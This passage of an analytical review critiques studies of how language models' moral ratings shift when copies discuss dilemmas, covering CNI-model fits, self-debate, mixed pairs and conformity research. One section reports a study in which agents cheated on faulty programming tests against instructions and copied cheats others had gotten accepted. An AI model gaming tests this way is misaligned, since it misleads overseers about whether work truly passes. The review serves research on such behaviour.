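| Gemma3 | 0.45 (not significant) | −1.05 |
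| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 (not significant) | −1.92 |
| Llama3.3 | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.23 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 | 1.59 | 0.47 (borderline) |
| QwQ | 1.59 | 0.33 (not significant) |

No model clearly shows both halves of that pattern. Gemma3 comes closest. Its acceptance of standing by clearly falls, but the rise in its acceptance of acting could be chance. Qwen2.5 shows the reverse, with acceptance falling for acting and rising for standing by.

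This table also needs checking, because Qwen3 and QwQ have exactly the same estimate, standard error and z-value for harm by acting, which looks like a copying error. In the preprint's text, a boost for omissions is attributed to "Qwen3.5", which was not in the experiment and is presumably a mistake for Qwen2.5.

### Ratings in four kinds of dilemma

The comparison with people depends most on the CNI model, because Rokosz and colleagues used it to show that human groups are more sensitive to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues gave their language models the four types of dilemma that the CNI model requires. They name each type by whether action or omission has the better outcome, and whether that choice is congruent with the norm. For instance, the ordinary trolley problem is an "action-incongruent" dilemma, because acting does the most good but breaks a rule.

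The preprint compares group and solo ratings within each type of dilemma but doesn't estimate C, N or I. The poster explains the three parameters and describes each model's "CNI profile", but it doesn't give estimates either. Ratings for any one type of dilemma reflect a mix of the parameters, so comparing ratings within a type can't separate them.

With all the models pooled, the only significant rise was in dilemmas where a norm requires the act and the act also does the most good (0.33 in log-odds, p = 0.045). Keshmirian and colleagues took this to mean that groups had become more sensitive to outcomes, with no change in their sensitivity to norms or their preference for inaction. They noted that human groups show the same pattern.

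But this type is the least informative. The outcome and the norm both favour acting, so a judge who refuses must ignore both and prefer inaction. The chance of accepting the act is therefore 1 − (1 − C)(1 − N)I. With the worked example's starting values (C = 0.2, N = 0.3 and I = 0.5), that is 72%. Acceptance rises to about 79% if C rises to 0.4, N rises to 0.48 or I falls to 0.38. So the result could mean that groups care more about outcomes, care more about rules, or are just readier to act.

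Results from the other three types could have distinguished between these, but only through the differences in acceptance between types, which are used to calculate C and N. Testing each type separately doesn't test those differences, because changes of about the same size can be significant in one type and narrowly miss significance in another.

On the trolley-type dilemmas, the models as a whole also didn't show a significant utilitarian boost, the effect that the analysis was supposed to explain.

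Keshmirian and colleagues drew their contrast with people from the individual models, and the profiles they gave changed between the preprint and the poster:

| Model | In the preprint | On the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | No CNI profile | Utilitarian only when the act stays within moral norms |
| GPT-4.1 | Overrides rules when the benefit is large | Impartial, more focused on outcomes |
| Llama3.3 | Maximises outcomes, mostly regardless of norms | Much the same |
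| Qwen2.5 | No CNI profile | Largely unaffected outside personal dilemmas |
| Qwen3 | More willing to violate norms in general | Readier to act when acting does the most good |
| QwQ | Maximises outcomes, however the case is framed | Readier to act when acting does the most good |

The evidence for some of these profiles is weak. GPT-4.1's profile in the preprint comes from a single significant result, with a p-value of 0.049, and QwQ's result has a p-value of 0.040. Six models and four types make 24 comparisons, of which about one should fall below 0.05 by chance. Unless the p-values are already adjusted for the number of comparisons, either result could easily be due to chance.

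Llama3.3's result is much stronger statistically, but it doesn't fit the preprint's label, "Outcome Optimizer", very well. Its groups moved towards the better outcome in two types of dilemma, but in a third they became more favourable to the choice with the worst outcome.

Gemma3's profile, "utilitarian only when actions remain within moral norms", conflicts with its result in the main experiment. There it had by far the largest boost in personal dilemmas, with its groups becoming much more accepting of killing someone by hand, which breaks one of the most serious moral norms. Either its response to the CNI-type dilemmas has a separate cause, or one of the two results is unreliable. Either way, the profile can't explain the boost.

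### Fitting the CNI model to pairs

Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, estimated C, N and I for single models and for pairs of copies of the same model. They tested Qwen-1.5-14B and Llama3-8B, both released in early 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. They used 12 dilemmas inspired by real events, each in the four versions. In one story, a president can veto or approve a ransom for a kidnapped journalist, and the kidnappers will spend it on either weapons or food for their families, depending on the version.

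The three models judged very differently from people when they were alone and unobserved. Their C ranged from 0 to 0.05, compared with 0.13 to 0.27 in the human studies. Qwen accepted no forbidden acts, and its I of 1 means it never acted unless a consequence or a norm called for it. DeepSeek-R1 had an I of 0.21, so it leaned heavily towards acting.

Wu and Deng tested pairs of copies under two conditions. In the parallel condition, they told each copy that it and a partner would decide separately and then see each other's answers. In the joint condition, they told each copy that the two would decide together and would have to answer again if they disagreed. The copies answered yes or no with a certainty score, and the prompt included the words "no explanation is needed", so they did not argue with each other. Both conditions involved a partner, so neither tested a model working alone.

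Joint decisions lowered both N and I for Qwen, significantly according to Wu and Deng, and changed no parameter significantly for the other two models. That sounds like groups caring less about norms. The acceptance rates behind it are less impressive. Nearly all of them are exact twelfths, as one would expect if a model gave the same answer to a story all ten times. That isn't surprising, because Wu and Deng had set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero. Their rates translate into these numbers of stories out of 12:

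| Model and condition | Forbidden, net benefit | Forbidden, net cost | Required, net benefit | Required, net cost | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, parallel | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, joint | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Llama3, parallel | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Llama3, joint | 2 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1, parallel | 8 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
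| DeepSeek-R1, joint | 8 | 6.1 | 11 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

Qwen's significant drop in N and I is a net change of three answers out of 48. It looks statistically solid because the analysis counts ten identical repeats of an answer as ten pieces of evidence. C rose by about 0.09 in both Llama3 and DeepSeek-R1, the same direction Rokosz and colleagues found in people. Llama3's rise comes from two answers. I don't think either change deserves much weight.

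Another difficulty is that two copies with the same prompt and a temperature of zero will nearly always give the same answer, so they rarely have a disagreement to resolve. The two conditions therefore differed mostly by a few sentences about deciding together. DeepSeek-R1 was a partial exception, since its half-numbers show that its copies sometimes disagreed.

The paper also contains misprints. In the table for single models, Qwen's confidence intervals for N and I are swapped, so an N of 0.50 appears with an interval from 0.87 to 1.13. This doesn't affect the figures for pairs, which agree with the acceptance rates. A table of certainty scores for the pairs lists "Owen-Turbo" where Qwen-1.5-14B should be, so there is some doubt about which model was used in the pairs.

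The first column, which covers the trolley-type stories, may be the most useful part of the study. Joint decisions made without exchanging arguments added only one acceptance across all three models, which is practically no utilitarian boost. That would fit the idea that copies of a model have to read one another's arguments before they shift, but the support is weak because the study used old models and few stories.

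### How different from people?

On their poster, Keshmirian and colleagues write that people become more utilitarian in groups "solely" because they become more sensitive to outcomes, while models do so in various ways. "Solely" is too strong, because Rokosz and colleagues found no differences in N and I but did not show that there are none.

The comparison is also uneven. The human result is an average over many groups, and Keshmirian and colleagues read the models' pooled result as matching it. The contrast appears only when they look at the models one by one, and nobody has done the same for human groups. Some committees might become more attentive to outcomes and others laxer about rules, and the average would hide the difference.

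Even if the Oxford results turned out to show greater impartiality, that wouldn't establish a contrast either. Rokosz and colleagues measured sensitivity to consequences, not impartial beneficence, and both could increase in the same group. A group that comes to care more equally about everyone might well give more weight to how many people an act will save, and so have a higher C.

The finding that the models differ from one another does hold up. In the dilemmas about harm by acting, discussion made Qwen3 much more accepting of that harm and Qwen2.5 much less so. Both results are highly significant, and if the sign were reversed, the two models would still have moved in opposite directions. So these models, which the same developer released seven months apart, can't both be responding as an average human group does.

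It is still unknown whether either of them is, or whether any of the other four are. The models have already rated all four types of dilemma, alone and in groups. Counting ratings of 5 or more as acceptance and fitting C, N and I to each condition would give a first answer without running new discussions.

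## Changing who is in the group: mixed models, assigned views and self-debate

Keshmirian and colleagues also looked for the cause of the boost by keeping the dilemmas fixed and changing who discussed them. In the main experiment, every copy talked only to copies of the same model, and none had an assigned point of view. That design can't show whether the boost requires a partner at all, or whether the partner has to be the same model. In three follow-up experiments, the researchers had a model debate with itself, paired different models with each other, and told some copies which moral outlook to reason from.

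### A model debating with itself

A copy in a six-round discussion works on a dilemma for much longer than a copy that answers once, so the extra reflection, rather than the partner, may raise the rating. To test this, Keshmirian and colleagues had a single model repeatedly criticise and revise its own reasoning. If ratings rose as much as they did in groups, reflection without a partner would be enough to produce the increase.

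Their poster gives no result for the self-debate experiment. An unofficial online summary of the paper by Keshmirian and colleagues states that self-debate produced no significant boost. The summary is a poor source, however, because it gives 0.31 as the shift for personal dilemmas when that is the shift for all dilemmas together. The self-debate result is best treated as unconfirmed.

The experiment is worth doing, because models often change their answers when nobody has argued with them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave multiple-choice knowledge questions to five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Where the copies disagreed, each one answered again under three separate conditions:

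| What the copy saw before answering again | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the other copies | 37% |
| The other copies' answers | 47% |
| Their answers and their reasoning | 51% |

The first row shows that discussion does not explain the whole 51%. The instructions also affected how often copies changed their answers. On another set of questions, copies changed 8.8% of their answers when the prompt asked them to answer again, and 16.7% when it asked them to reconsider. In every round of the moral experiment, the group prompt invited copies to adjust their opinion.

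These questions had right answers, and the copies' changes went in all directions. The boost is a rise in average ratings, which a general readiness to revise doesn't explain. Models also differ in how often they revise. When reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%, so self-debate results for one model may not hold for another.

Self-debate has a weakness as a control, because it removes the partner and adds criticism at the same time. In the published discussion about the two children, the copies praised each other in every turn after the first, and neither argued for a lower rating. In self-debate, by contrast, the model has to criticise its own reasoning. If self-debate really produces no boost, that criticism may be the reason.

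Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with isolated self-correction on maths and knowledge questions. As an extra control, they had copies of the model read reasoning about unrelated problems. In a moral experiment, the same control would show how much of any shift in judgement comes simply from adding a lot of other text to the prompt.

### Pairing different models

In the second follow-up, Keshmirian and colleagues compared pairs of the same model with pairs of different models and pairs of models of different sizes. The table gives the shift in log-odds from solo to group for each, and how that shift would change a hypothetical starting share of 20% of ratings.

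| Pairing | Shift in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.29 | 1.3 | 25% |
| Different models | −0.30 | 0.74 | 16% |
| Different sizes | 1.40 | 4.1 | 50% |

At face value, models become more accepting of the sacrifice after talking with a copy of themselves and less accepting after talking with a different model. Mixed pairs presumably talk for as many rounds, so this is evidence against longer reflection or longer prompts being the cause. The difference between the two shifts is more than five times its standard error, if the two estimates are independent.

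But the gap could also come from which models went into the pairs. The models differ greatly when they judge alone. In the preprint, Keshmirian and colleagues report a difference of 2.13 in log-odds between QwQ and GPT-4.1, so QwQ's odds of a rating above any given point were about 8.4 times as high. The regression formula on the poster has no term for the model. If the solo ratings covered all six models equally and the mixed pairs left out QwQ, the mixed pairs would score about 0.28 lower even without any effect of discussion, which is almost the entire shift of −0.30. Keshmirian and colleagues may well have matched the models in both conditions, but the poster doesn't list the pairs.

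The 1.40 for different sizes is harder to interpret. The unofficial summary calls it a reversal towards deontological judgment, but the poster appears to show a very large utilitarian boost, since the same table marks a fall with a minus sign. A boost is more likely, though the sign problems in the preprint are a reason to check the code. The row also contains an error, because 1.40 divided by its standard error of 0.17 is 8.2, not the 9.28 given in the table.

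A smaller model might be more accepting of sacrifices when it judges alone, which could produce a large positive figure without any persuasion. It might also make the larger model more accepting during the discussion. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that adding a weaker model to a debate can leave a stronger one performing worse than if they had not talked. Separate ratings for each model, before and after the discussion, would show which of these happened.

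### Assigning moral views

In the last follow-up, Keshmirian and colleagues told copies of a model to reason in a deontological, utilitarian or neutral way. They compared the ratings at the start of the discussion with the joint ratings that followed. Pairs of deontological copies became more utilitarian (+0.377, p = 0.010), while pairs with one deontological and one utilitarian copy became less so (−0.323, p < 0.0001). The poster doesn't give the unit, which could be log-odds or points on the scale.

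Both measurements come from the group condition, so the group instructions alone can't explain the change between them. This is an improvement on the main experiment. But the first measurement isn't quite a clean baseline, because the copy that speaks second has already read its partner's opening argument and has probably been influenced by it.

The two deontological copies are both instructed to follow moral rules, yet they are more willing to break one after discussion. This is surprising if discussion is an exchange of reasons. Part of the explanation may be that their first ratings are near the bottom of the scale, where there is more room to rise than to fall.

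An assigned outlook may also weaken as the transcript grows and the instruction becomes a smaller part of the prompt. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney studied how unstable assigned personas are in discussions between models in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (2024), before they worked with Keshmirian on the moral experiment.

Meeting halfway would leave a mixed pair's average unchanged. The average falls only if the utilitarian copy moves further than the other, as when copies that open at 6 and 2 settle on 3.7 rather than 4.

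That could be because a utilitarian outlook is more flexible. Someone who judges by outcomes can count other people's objections as one more bad outcome, whereas a flat ban on killing leaves less room for compromise. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) introduces a system for staging debates between AI personas with different ethical outlooks, and two of these debates illustrate the point. On the Oxford Uehiro blog, Zohny describes how both debates were about allocating ventilators and the same policy won 4–2 each time, although some of the panel had changed. The consequentialist moved from the losing side to the winning one after taking account of lawsuits, distress among staff and lost public trust. The Kantian ended up in the minority, holding that character and duty forbid removing a ventilator for someone else's gain.

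The poster gives no result for a pair of utilitarian copies. If their ratings fell, this would suggest that assigned views fade or that ratings drift away from the ends of the scale. If their ratings rose, discussion would seem to make copies more accepting of the sacrifice, whatever view they started with.

### What might cause the shift

These experiments make it possible to compare the main candidate explanations. Each makes a different set of predictions about how ratings should move:

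| | Copies of one model | Two deontological copies | One copy of each outlook | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Found** | up | up | down | down |
| Longer reflection favours the sacrifice | up | up | up | up |
| Pressure to agree | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Hearing mostly one side's arguments | down | down | no change | down |
| Amplifying the initial leaning | down | down | depends on the start | down |
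| Drift towards the middle | up | up | depends on the start | up |

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) found in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* that models in groups tend to align their answers with those of their peers. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) covers more than 2,500 simulated debates, in which models assigned a neutral view drifted towards the majority or the more persuasive side. But conformity can move the average only if copies yield more readily in one direction than in the other. If deontological copies yield less readily, that would explain the fall in mixed pairs, but not why two such copies become less deontological when they talk to each other.

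Ratings rose in same-model groups and in deontological pairs. If repeated exposure to one side's arguments were the cause, ratings should have fallen among copies that lean against the sacrifice, because each copy reads the other's objections on top of its own. The explanation could still hold if a copy that begins by rejecting the sacrifice has more left to add in favour of it. But in the two-children discussion, the later turns added almost nothing new in favour of saving a life.

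Amplification, the group polarisation mentioned earlier, does not require arguments, since each copy could treat agreement as a reason to be more confident. But it also predicts a fall in the same-model groups and deontological pairs.

Drift towards the middle fits the results better. It correctly predicts the rise in same-model groups and in deontological pairs, and it can account for the fall in mixed pairs if they started above 4. But it doesn't explain the fall in pairs of different models. All six models averaged below 4 when they judged alone, so drift should have raised those pairs' ratings too. If the −0.30 shift reflects which models were in the pairs, drift would be the simplest explanation for the direction of the other shifts. It still wouldn't explain why Gemma3 moved so much further than models with lower solo ratings, or why the copies in the two-children discussion went well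 past the middle.

Another pattern is not in any of these rows. Ratings rose when partners were like-minded and fell when they were not. Perhaps partners who already agree have nothing to argue about but still have to write something in every round, so they add context and sympathy for the person in the dilemma, and their ratings gradually rise. When partners disagree, one of them may keep defending the rule against killing. This explanation fits the published discussion, but it was made after seeing the results. Pairing two utilitarian copies would again be a good test, since they should become even more accepting if the explanation is right.

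### How group size and approval matter

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) show why a group's leaning can be hard to predict from its members' leanings. They used a naming game in which two agents at a time each pick one of two words and score points if the words match. Each agent sees a record of its last five encounters. All the agents in a group use the same model. The four models tested include QwQ, which was also in the moral experiment.

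To simulate large groups with less computation, Flint and colleagues first measured how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible record, then had simulated agents choose words with those probabilities. Interaction amplified the model's initial preference in some groups, and in others reversed it or created a preference where there had been almost none. Without a record, Llama 3.1 was more likely to choose "straight" than "gay", yet groups of six or more settled on "gay".

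A standard mathematical version of the game, in which each agent's preference is fixed, produces only amplification. The reversals depend on how a model responds to what has already happened. Moral ratings could behave similarly. A copy that starts at 2 might be easier to move up than down, and you couldn't tell this from its solo rating. The analogy is limited because agents in the naming game earn points for matching and mostly don't exchange reasons. When agents gave short justifications, larger groups still showed stronger collective preferences, but Flint and colleagues have not yet mapped reversals in that version.

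Group size also mattered. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to roughly 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A boost measured in groups of two or three may therefore not predict well how a committee of 20 copies would behave.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how rule-breaking spreads. Agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, though their instructions forbade it. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents built on six commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5.

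Among agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in the team's record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. This suggests that agents were influenced both by the approval and by seeing a solution that worked. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% after it saw one accepted cheat, even though it had the smallest boost in personal dilemmas. So susceptibility to a group doesn't look like a fixed trait of a model. But the incentives differ, because cheating lets an agent pass a test, while a copy gains nothing by giving a footbridge case a higher rating. The cheating also served no greater good, so the experiments concern conformity and permission rather than utilitarian judgment.

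In Vaid's experiments, agents in teams initially cheated more often than agents working alone, even before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team prompt, which told agents that their code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68, so the difference came from the prompt rather than from being in a team. The consensus instruction in the moral experiment should be checked in the same way.

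In the other comparison, agents saw an identical cheat presented either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. They copied it in all 84 cases when it was presented as the teammate's and in 72 of 84 when it was presented as their own, so most of its influence didn't depend on having a partner. Researchers could do the same with a moral discussion by presenting the partner's turns as the copy's own earlier thoughts. That would isolate the effect of a partner better than self-debate, because the arguments would be the same in both conditions.

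### What stays when the group is gone

People in Munich mostly returned to their first ratings when they judged alone again, whereas the models' private ratings stayed high. Vaid's results suggest that much of this difference depends on what remains in the prompt. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents received a new problem and an empty team record. Of those that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem. When new agents took over with only the previous agents' notes, 39% cheated, which is close to the ordinary rate.

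A copy rating a dilemma in private still has the transcript in its prompt, so it is like the agent who continues the conversation. It lacks a private view from before the discussion, which each person in Munich had and could return to. An experiment could supply one by having each copy write a private rating and argument before the discussion, then including both in the final prompt with the transcript. If the copy went back to its first rating, that would be closer to what the people did.

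Varying what the copy sees at the end would help to separate persuasion from conformity. Hao and colleagues looked at answers that GPT-4o copies kept when they reconsidered alone. In 29% of these cases, the copy switched to another copy's answer after seeing the answers without any reasons. Switching can be sensible on a knowledge question, because other people's answers are evidence, but a copy learns little about a moral question from seeing that another copy of itself gave a rating of 5. If seeing ratings without arguments raised private ratings as much as seeing the whole transcript did, persuasion would be an unlikely explanation for the boost.

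### Mixed groups and built-in dissent as remedies

Keshmirian and colleagues recommend building dissent into groups of models, and describe a mix of moral outlooks as a promising way to undo the boost. Their evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the fall of 0.323 in mixed-view pairs is measured from the start of the discussion, when one of the two copies already has instructions to reason as a utilitarian. If the figure is in rating points, a pair that opens at 4 would end at about 3.7, which is still more accepting than the highest average solo rating among the six models, 3.56. To show that the mixture removes the boost, the researchers would need to compare the final ratings with solo ratings from copies that have no assigned outlook.

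Pairs of different models ended below the solo ratings, if the −0.30 is sound. That isn't obviously an improvement, because the shift is as large as in same-model pairs, but in the opposite direction. A hospital that wanted its models' considered solo judgment would get a distorted version from either kind of pair. Greater reluctance to accept harm might be justified in some cases and harmful in others, for instance if the group also became less willing to accept a small harm that prevents a disaster. If the positive sign for different sizes is right, pairing a large model with a small one is the worst choice, even though it would count as a mixed group and would probably be cheaper to run.

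A lone dissenter may not change much in a larger group. Hao and colleagues tested this on questions with a right answer by giving copies of GPT-4o four other answers to read and controlling how many were correct. With none correct, the copies were right 5.6% of the time. One correct answer raised this only to 14%, but two raised it to 61% and three to 89%. Adding one rule-minded copy to a group of five may therefore have very little effect.

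The timing of an objection also matters. In Vaid's teams, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Agents also ignored an honest agent's note when it appeared above that agent's code in the record rather than in the team chat. If moral discussions work similarly, a dissenter should speak before the copies have settled on a rating. The copies in the two-children discussion had agreed on 5 by the fifth turn. However, Vaid's warnings pointed to a rule in the instructions and to a plainly faulty test, an advantage that a moral dissenter lacks.

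For many purposes, it is simpler to ask several copies separately and average their ratings. This can't produce a boost, because no copy reads what another has written. It also loses any benefit of discussion, but in Hao and colleagues' main test there was none. Majority votes were correct 77.35% of the time both when each copy had reconsidered alone and when the copies had read one another's reasoning, and exchanging reasoning used 57% more text. Discussion might still be more useful on moral questions, where a copy can overlook a consideration that another raises. One could keep that benefit by collecting the considerations from all the copies and giving the list, without any ratings, to a fresh copy to judge.

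## Everyday disputes and dividing resources: judgments without a sacrifice

A group that accepts more sacrifices may care more about total welfare, or it may mind the harm less. Cases without a sacrifice help distinguish these explanations. If discussion makes judges care more about total welfare, they should also prefer larger totals when dividing money, even if some people get very little.

Everyday disputes are a less direct test of how groups judge sacrifices, because blaming one side is neither a utilitarian nor a deontological answer. But they show how models influence one another when nobody's life is at stake.

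### Three models decide who was at fault

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had models debate 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models were GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all released by April 2025. The five possible verdicts on each post were that the poster was at fault, the other party was, both were, neither was, or more information was needed.

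In the simultaneous format, two models each gave a verdict and a short explanation without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, they read each other's answers and answered again, for up to four rounds. The instructions made the correct verdict the first priority and told the models not to switch just to reach a consensus. The prompt for the sacrificial dilemmas instead made consensus the goal.

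A debate ended as soon as the two models agreed, so a model could revise its verdict only after a disagreement. The last column below therefore shows the number of posts where a model revised its verdict, divided by the number where the two had disagreed.

| Debate | Disagreed at first | Posts where each model revised | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 34% | GPT 3.1%, Claude 28.2% | GPT 9%, Claude 83% |
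| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 46% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | GPT 1%, Gemini 89% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47–50% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | About 70% each |

(The published outcomes for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, hence the range.)

GPT-4.1 almost never gave way, while the other two usually did. But a model that revised its verdict did not always end up agreeing with its opponent. When Gemini debated GPT-4.1, it revised its verdict on 41.2% of posts, but the two reached a late agreement on only 29.0%. So on at least 12% of posts, Gemini changed its verdict and the debate still ended in disagreement.

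GPT-4.1 behaves very differently when the models take turns. It and Claude agreed within one round on nearly 90% of posts if Claude spoke first, but on only about 40% if GPT-4.1 did, less than the 66% when neither could see the other's verdict. Perhaps Claude was reacting against what it had read. Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates and found that each earlier verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving that verdict by 8.7, compared with 5.2 for Gemini and only 1.05 for Claude. GPT-4.1 therefore follows whoever speaks before it, but sticks to a verdict once it has given one.

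Copies in the sacrificial dilemmas also spoke in turn, and GPT-4.1 was one of the models. The first copy's rating could have strongly influenced those discussions, and a version with simultaneous turns would show how much.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each model alone on all the posts, three times, with no mention of a debate. GPT-4.1 and Claude gave similar verdicts alone and in the first round of a debate, but Gemini did not. Alone, it blamed only the other party in 26% to 27% of cases. In the first round of a debate, before it had read anyone else's verdict, this rose to 51% or 52%, while the share of cases where it blamed both sides fell from about 24% to 7%. Being told about a debate was therefore enough to change Gemini's verdicts, and the group instructions could have had a similar effect in the sacrificial dilemmas.

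### The values they cited

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT-4.1 more often cited personal autonomy, consent and honest communication. Claude more often cited constructive dialogue, reconciliation and managing emotions, and Gemini more often cited empathy. When Claude or Gemini changed a verdict, it often adopted GPT-4.1's values of personal liberty. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict, but when it did, it most often adopted empathy.

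Models that agreed on a verdict cited more of the same values. The overlap, on the measure that Machidon and colleagues used, averaged 0.42 to 0.48 when the models agreed and 0.27 to 0.32 when they didn't. For comparison, when Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same explanations twice, its two sets of labels overlapped by only 0.64.

These labels can't show a utilitarian shift, because none of them stands for total welfare. The closest are the public good and protecting people from harm. The values cited in a model's messages also depend on its instructions. When the researchers told the models to emphasise empathy, the share of GPT-4.1's messages to Claude that cited empathy rose from 26% to 49%.

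The revisions do bear on another explanation for the boost, that discussion makes models more sympathetic to the person in the dilemma. In debates with GPT-4.1, which usually sided with the poster, the other models became more lenient. Gemini's most common revision was from blaming the poster to blaming the other party, and Claude's was from blaming both to blaming only the other party. But when Claude and Gemini debated each other, the most common revision for each was towards blaming both, which for Claude meant becoming harsher on the poster. At least in debates between different models, leniency seems to have come from having a lenient partner. Copies of one model might still become more sympathetic when they debate each other.

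Sachdeva and van Nuenen used the Reddit commenters' verdicts to select the posts that people disagreed about most. These posts are a good test of how models handle disagreement, but they have no clear human verdict to compare the debates with.

### Agreement with fewer facts

*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the verdicts of groups of models with human verdicts, though it mainly studies what information models lose during discussion. It uses 710 contested stories from Scruples, a collection of posts from the same Reddit forum with human judgments of each. It also uses a larger set of news stories. Each discussion normally took place between copies of one model, either GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen 3.5 Flash.

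First, GPT-5 broke each story into short factual statements (about 12 per Scruples story) and marked those that could change the verdict (about eight). Each copy then received some of the facts and an assigned answer to the question "Is the author wrong?" It wrote an opening post that was supposed to mention all the facts it had received. Over three rounds, the copies read one another's posts and updated their own, and GPT-5 checked which facts the posts still mentioned.

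After three rounds in which every copy could read every other copy's posts, 47% of the important facts in the Scruples stories still appeared in at least one GPT-4.1 copy's post, compared with 77% for Gemini and 78% for Qwen. GPT-4.1 writes much shorter summaries than the other two when it works alone, so its brevity may explain some of the loss.

A model also loses some facts when it rewrites its own text. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 copies that revised their posts without reading anyone else's lost 19% of the important facts, compared with 68% in a full discussion. Most of the loss therefore depends on copies reading each other's posts. However, in later rounds each copy received the latest posts without the original facts, so a fact that every copy had dropped was hard to recover. Copies discussing a sacrificial dilemma received the full story at every turn and probably lost less.

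Wan and colleagues also report how well each copy kept its own facts, but these figures make the loss look larger than it was, because a copy's score falls when it learns a fact from the others. In one story, a woman plans to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport and to go on holiday without him if he misses the deadline. One copy began with six facts. By the end, it had kept two of them and picked up one from the others. Two of these seven facts were in both its starting and final sets, an overlap of 29%. If the copy had kept the same two facts and learned nothing from the others, it would have scored 33%. The group-level figures avoid this problem because the group as a whole starts with every fact.

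The researchers used entropy to measure how much views narrowed. Entropy is highest when opinion is evenly split and zero when everyone agrees. If a share p of the copies answers yes, entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). For six copies, a three-to-three split gives 0.69 and a five-to-one split gives 0.45. Entropy fell in every round, and the discussions ended with much less variety than real discussions on social media.

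Some of that convergence is expected, because the copies began by defending answers they had been given. On the Scruples stories, the final majority matched the model's answer to a direct question in 66% to 76% of cases. So the groups partly returned to what the model would have said alone, whereas in personal sacrificial dilemmas they moved away from it.

Telling the copies to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly any more facts. A mix of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 60% of the important facts in the news stories, compared with 36% for a mix of three GPT models. Most of this difference could come from Gemini and Qwen keeping more facts than GPT-4.1, rather than from diversity. Groups made up only of GPT-4.1, only of Gemini or only of Qwen kept 32%, 65% and 72%, which average 56%, close to the 60% for the mix.

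To compare models with people, Wan and colleagues chose 100 Scruples stories on which human judges almost all agreed and a single model, given the whole story, had reached the same verdict. After group discussion, the models' majority verdict contradicted the human consensus in 19.2% of these cases.

This shows that discussion can lead a group to get an easy judgment wrong, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The researchers left out the cases the single model got wrong, so it scored 100% and the group could not score higher. The copies also started with partial information and assigned answers, some of them wrong. A fairer baseline would be the majority vote of the same copies before they talked. Without it, we can't tell whether lost facts explain the 19.2%, as the researchers suggest.

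### One division, four answers

A clearer test of whether groups favour total welfare is to have them divide something. Suppose a committee must choose how three people will share some money:

| Option | Shares | Total | Lowest share | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 8, 1 | 24 | 1 | 14 |
| B | 12, 7, 3 | 22 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 8, 6, 5 | 19 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

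Maximising the total leads to option A, equalising the shares leads to D, and making the worst-off person as well off as possible (the maximin rule) leads to C. A fourth rule sets a floor and then maximises the total among the options that meet it. This rule leads to A with a floor of 1, B with a floor of 3, and C with a floor of 5.

A committee that moves from D to C increases the total from 12 to 19, even if its members care only about the worst-off. If C and D were the only options, this would look like a move towards utilitarianism. Option A is needed to distinguish concern for the worst-off from utilitarianism, because a committee that wanted the largest total would choose A.

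Money also differs from welfare, because an extra unit usually does more for someone with 1 than for someone with 15. If each person's welfare is the square root of their share, the totals become 7.70 for A, 7.84 for B, 7.51 for C and 6 for D, so a utilitarian should choose B. Choosing a floor is therefore compatible with utilitarianism, and choosing the largest sum of money regardless of who gets it is not good evidence of utilitarianism.

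### People choosing rules for income

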